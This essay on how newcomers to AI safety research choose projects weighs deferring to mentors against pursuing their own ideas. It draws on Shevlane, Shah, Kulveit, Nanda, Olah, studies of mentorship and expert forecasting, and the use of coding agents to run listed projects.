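Without a comparison of that kind, the dispute over borrowed ideas rests mostly on argument and personal experience. Toby Shevlane argued for borrowing when he was finishing a PhD in AI governance, telling early-stage researchers that 80 to 100% of their project ideas are bad. By a project idea he meant a topic plus a way of framing the problem and some notion of what the results might be.

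Shevlane thought that, ideally, somebody senior would tell the newcomer what to work on. But this takes up senior people's time, and they don't want to hand their best ideas to someone who may carry them out badly. If he is right, some of the best ideas never reach a published list. His fallback was to write down at least ten ideas, ask a senior person to rank the best few, and watch for signs of real interest. This gives a newcomer practice in coming up with ideas, which an idea list doesn't.

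One of Shevlane's papers began this way. He noticed AI researchers defending the open release of a language model with an argument from computer security, and he doubted that the comparison held. A colleague called the point original, a senior researcher was enthusiastic, and Shevlane dropped other work to write it up. Two years later, he thought he could explain much better why the idea was good. A later proposal of his got a lukewarm response, but he started the paper anyway, and people became excited once they saw a draft.

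### How long to defer

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that young researchers vary too much for one formula. He said some have great ideas and should mostly ignore their seniors' taste. He also thought the advice suited AI governance better than fields that haven't settled their main questions, because senior people in governance can split a big question into parts and hand them out.

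Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind with a PhD from Berkeley, defended Shevlane. He guessed that more than 95% of incoming AI PhD students at Berkeley have bad ideas in Shevlane's sense, even though the programme is very selective. Asked to give more weight to the students who turned out best, he guessed over 50% and probably over 80%. He had no survey behind these figures. His explanation was that junior researchers often don't know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or lack the intuitions that come from hands-on research. He favoured deferring to experts for about three years and trusting one's own intuitions after that.

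Kulveit worried that during those three years, a student might start with a question that has no experts, move to a nearby one that has supervisors and established methods, and gradually stop caring about the first. By his account, for example, physicists spent decades steering students away from asking what quantum mechanics means and towards hard calculations, and so discovered much of the basis of quantum computing later than they could have.

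Shah thought this sounded like a just-so story, though he said he didn't know the subject well enough to judge it. He accepted that people sometimes lose the question they started with, but he would still bet against any particular junior researcher's intuition. Even if that is a good bet, a policy of deferring could still do harm. If 95 out of 100 students gain a little from deferring, but one of the other five would have opened up a new field, the net effect depends on how valuable that student's question was.

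Surveying former students probably wouldn't settle this. Shah predicted that over 80% of Berkeley's AI PhDs would call their first ideas significantly worse than their later ones. Kulveit replied that such a result wouldn't show they should have deferred more. He also suspected that most of those quantum physicists would have endorsed their acquired taste if asked in the fourth year of a PhD. People judge their old ideas by standards they learned later, so they would probably give the same answer whether their training had improved their taste or only made it conventional.

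### Borrowing an idea without its owner

Shah defended deference, but he rejected getting a project idea from a senior person and then working on it alone, because he thought continuing feedback was essential. Most people who use an open list are doing roughly what he advised against.

In his example, Bob, a newcomer, asks Alice, an alignment expert, what is most valuable to work on, and she says "probably robustness of neural networks". Her answer compresses a detailed picture of how AI might go wrong and which solutions might help. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve a kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind and that doesn't help with alignment.

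Shah thinks Bob should first work out how solving robustness would reduce the risk from AI. Suppose Bob does this and comes to prefer impact regularisation, which means training an AI system to avoid large side effects. Alice is still more likely to be right about which topic matters more. But Shah supposes that Bob has a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, which he understands poorly, and a 50% chance on impact regularisation, which he has thought through. Robustness would have to be more than 50 times as valuable to be the better choice, and Shah doubts that it is.

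The percentages are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on the gap between them. Alice could narrow that gap by supervising Bob, and Shah thought Bob would probably have more direct impact carrying out her agenda under her guidance than with either solo project. When another reader asked how this example fitted with advice to defer, Shah replied that Alice gives Bob about five minutes, whereas Shevlane's method involves hours of feedback from several people.

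Lists can also narrow the gap a little. Nanda's explanations of why each area matters, and Open Philanthropy's criteria for what a proposal must be compared with, include some of the reasoning that Alice left out. A one-line entry includes almost none. Before starting a project, a reader could test whether they understand the reasoning by trying to write a paragraph on how the finished project would help, without looking at the list. A reader who can't is in Bob's position.

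*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from 2022, also treats feedback as the main reason to work on someone else's idea. It advises students to take a topic their supervisor finds interesting, because pursuing their own ideas is risky early on and usually means less mentorship. It says they needn't worry about whether the project helps with alignment. It recommends choosing a supervisor who has time and supervises well, and notes that this tends not to be the most famous one. By that reasoning, a mediocre idea with weekly supervision could teach a newcomer more than an excellent idea from a list.

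### Learning the fast skills first

Nanda's 2025 advice is mostly about the order in which to learn research skills, which he sorts by how quickly a person finds out whether they did well. Feedback on writing and debugging an experiment comes within minutes or hours. Feedback on deciding what to prioritise, or when to give up on a direction, takes weeks. Coming up with good research ideas is the slowest skill to learn because feedback takes months, so he tells beginners to "cheat" and start with well-scoped problems, such as extending an existing paper.

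A beginner spends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, the researcher works in sprints of one or two weeks, reviewing each sprint at the end and moving on to something else unless the work is going very well. Generating ideas becomes a priority only at this point, and Nanda suggests that researchers who have a mentor try to imitate the mentor's taste.

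On this schedule, a beginner works on other people's ideas for weeks before starting to practise coming up with their own, so Kulveit's worry applies much less than it does to three years of deference. But the schedule depends on quick experiments, so somebody drafting one of Finnveden's norms would still have to rely on other people's judgement.

*how to be an ai safety research engineer* similarly says that new people often do well to use senior researchers' ideas, because taste is slow and difficult to build. How far they need to move beyond those ideas depends on the job they want. In a career *FAQ* (2021), Shah separates research leads, who set the direction, from helpers, who mainly carry out other people's projects. Never learning to invent projects is a serious problem for a lead, but a helper can still have a good career.

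### Practising taste directly

Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) suggests ways to develop research taste faster. Olah, an interpretability researcher, thinks taste is hard to learn because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher may get only a few results a year to learn from. His exercises give far more feedback, but it is noisier.

In the first exercise, the researcher writes down some ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ones they disagree about. In another, the researcher watches what happens when other people try ideas the researcher once had. Olah admits it can hurt to see someone else publish them, but the researcher learns the result without doing the work. Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, reading the history of science, and asking where one's own research community has been wrong in the last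 few years.

Olah also suggests that people who try to find the perfect problem before doing any research help with someone else's project in an area that interests them. This gives them hands-on experience without committing them to the topic for years. But he also describes PhD students who change their interests into something an adviser will accept, and end up with compromises that are neither good research nor good practice. He generally favours moving to a group that shares the student's interests, once the student has thought hard about what those are. Otherwise, he suggests that students adopt their current group's interests for a while and try to exercise good taste within them.

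Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Two rules for good research taste*, is more doubtful that anyone can teach taste. He calls it "tacit knowledge that cannot be effectively transmitted without direct experience", although he still offers rules. One is to distrust a research direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has a lot of promise but no impressive results.

He learned this by spending years on Bayesian machine learning, which represents a model's uncertainty with probability distributions. When he began his PhD, the one successful algorithm of a certain kind had worked because it estimated its own uncertainty, which attracted him to the field. That success turned out to be more or less a one-off. Once he had mastered the field, he concluded that the approach would never work, and he felt that the professors and postdocs around him must have known and hadn't told him.

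Both sides can cite his story. He chose the field partly because difficult mathematics fascinated him, the kind of beginner's error Shevlane and Shah have in mind. But the experienced people around him didn't correct it, and some had presumably built careers on the same methods. Deferring to them would have kept him in the field.

Some of the replies Olah collected go further. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, said that most of his errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that people initially dismissed most of his best work. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, and noted that this could apply to his own advice. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's reply but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are much less likely to be asked for advice.

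### A rating exercise with listed projects

A newcomer can do Olah's first exercise with someone else's ideas, which trains them to choose ideas but not to invent them. Suppose a newcomer and a mentor independently score five listed projects by how worthwhile each would be as a three-month project. The ratings below are invented.

| Listed project | Newcomer | Mentor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer a model that sorts lists | 8 | 3 | 5 |
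| Rewrite a TinyStories model as Python code | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Test lie-detecting probes on unfamiliar datasets | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Compare spite in models trained on different games | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Search an ellipsoid in latent adversarial training | 5 | 5 | 0 |

They should spend most of their time on the first and fourth rows. The newcomer liked the sorting project because it has a clear answer. The mentor, who shares Nanda's later doubts about toy models, would have given it a 7 as a one-week exercise. The newcomer has learned that a project can be good practice without being worth three months of work.

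The newcomer had assumed that nobody could measure spite. The mentor describes a week-long first test along the lines Finnveden suggests. The newcomer then asks how to tell a spiteful model from one that has learned to treat every test question as a game. The mentor doesn't have a good answer and lowers the score to 5. Unlike a list, a mentor can change their mind in response to a question, and this is a large part of what they add.

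The average gap here is 2.4 points. If the two repeat the exercise with new projects three months later and the gap has fallen to 1, the newcomer has become much better at predicting this mentor's scores. That doesn't show that the newcomer has become better at predicting which projects succeed, because the mentor could be consistently wrong and the newcomer could be learning the same mistake.

A reader without a mentor can check their judgment against a list's stars. Open Philanthropy starred 8 of the 21 areas in its 2025 call. The reader can hide the stars, pick the eight areas that seem most valuable, and compare. Random guessing would match about three on average, and six or more only about once in 90 tries. A reader who matches six has probably understood much of the funder's thinking. One who matches only three would benefit from rereading the guide, starting with the areas they missed.

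Stars protect against shared mistakes even less than a mentor does, because the reader can't ask about the stars. An author's taste can also change. A reader who learned to predict Nanda's 2022 stars perfectly would have learned preferences that he had partly abandoned by 2025.

Finished projects offer a better check. The tracking sheet for Nanda's list links to work on some of the problems. A reader could write down how a one-layer model might sort a list, and what would count as evidence, before opening the paper by Bagiński and Kolly, and then compare those notes with what they found in a real model. This takes an evening and costs nothing, though it only covers problems that someone has finished and written up.

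### Evidence from mentors' students and experts' predictions

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, studied what became of mentors' students, using records of nearly 40,000 scientists who published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics or physics between 1960 and 2017. To separate the effect of mentoring from that of a mentor's fame, they compared students of mentors who would later win a prize with students of mentors who had similar records at the time but never won one.

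Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. They were also more likely to pioneer their own topics. Across the data, the most successful students worked on original topics rather than their mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor.

This fits the idea of learning from a mentor first and leaving the mentor's topics later, which is close to what Shah recommends. It is weaker evidence that leaving causes success. More able students may find it easier to leave, and matching on past records can't rule out that future prizewinners also picked better students. The outcomes are rare honours over whole careers in established sciences, so they are weak evidence on whether someone's first AI safety project should come from a list.

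In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested the expert judgement that newcomers would be deferring to. They asked 25 experts to compare pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of getting a model to break its rules, and say which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A language model that the researchers had trained on earlier pairs, and that could look up papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

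The result counts against using a mentor's score as a forecast, but the test was hard. Both ideas in a pair had been good enough to appear in a paper, so the hopeless ones that a mentor could reject in a minute were mostly missing. The experts also couldn't ask questions, and a benchmark score doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving. Shah's reasons for thinking that beginners' ideas are bad, such as not knowing the existing work, concern faults an expert can spot without predicting results. A newcomer should probably take a mentor seriously on whether an idea is new or relevant, but much less seriously on which of two sensible methods will perform better.

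### When an AI agent can run the project

Olah's exercises substitute for running an experiment, and AI agents are making experiments easier to run. *Thoughts on AI in academia* is by an academic who keeps a private list of a few dozen project ideas in statistical genetics, suitable for a PhD student's trial period in a lab. He turned nine into prompts and asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude, to carry them out. He described each project only in outline, as he might to a colleague who knew the area. He concluded that such models can now mimic PhD-level capabilities.

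A newcomer could do the same with an idea list by predicting the outcomes of nine projects, having agents attempt them all, and comparing the results with the predictions. In a few weeks, they might see as many results as Olah thought a researcher would see in years. This would suit Nanda's easier problems and the probe experiments in Open Philanthropy's guide, where code can produce most of the answer. It would help little with a project whose success depends on whether governments accept a norm.

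The results would still need checking. If an agent reports that a probe failed, the idea may be bad or the agent may have mislabelled the data, and a beginner would have trouble telling which. If Garriga-Alonso is right about direct experience, someone who reads nine summaries also misses the odd results and dead ends from which researchers seem to learn much of their taste. A sensible compromise would be to do one or two of the projects by hand first, then give the agents the rest and read their raw outputs before their conclusions.
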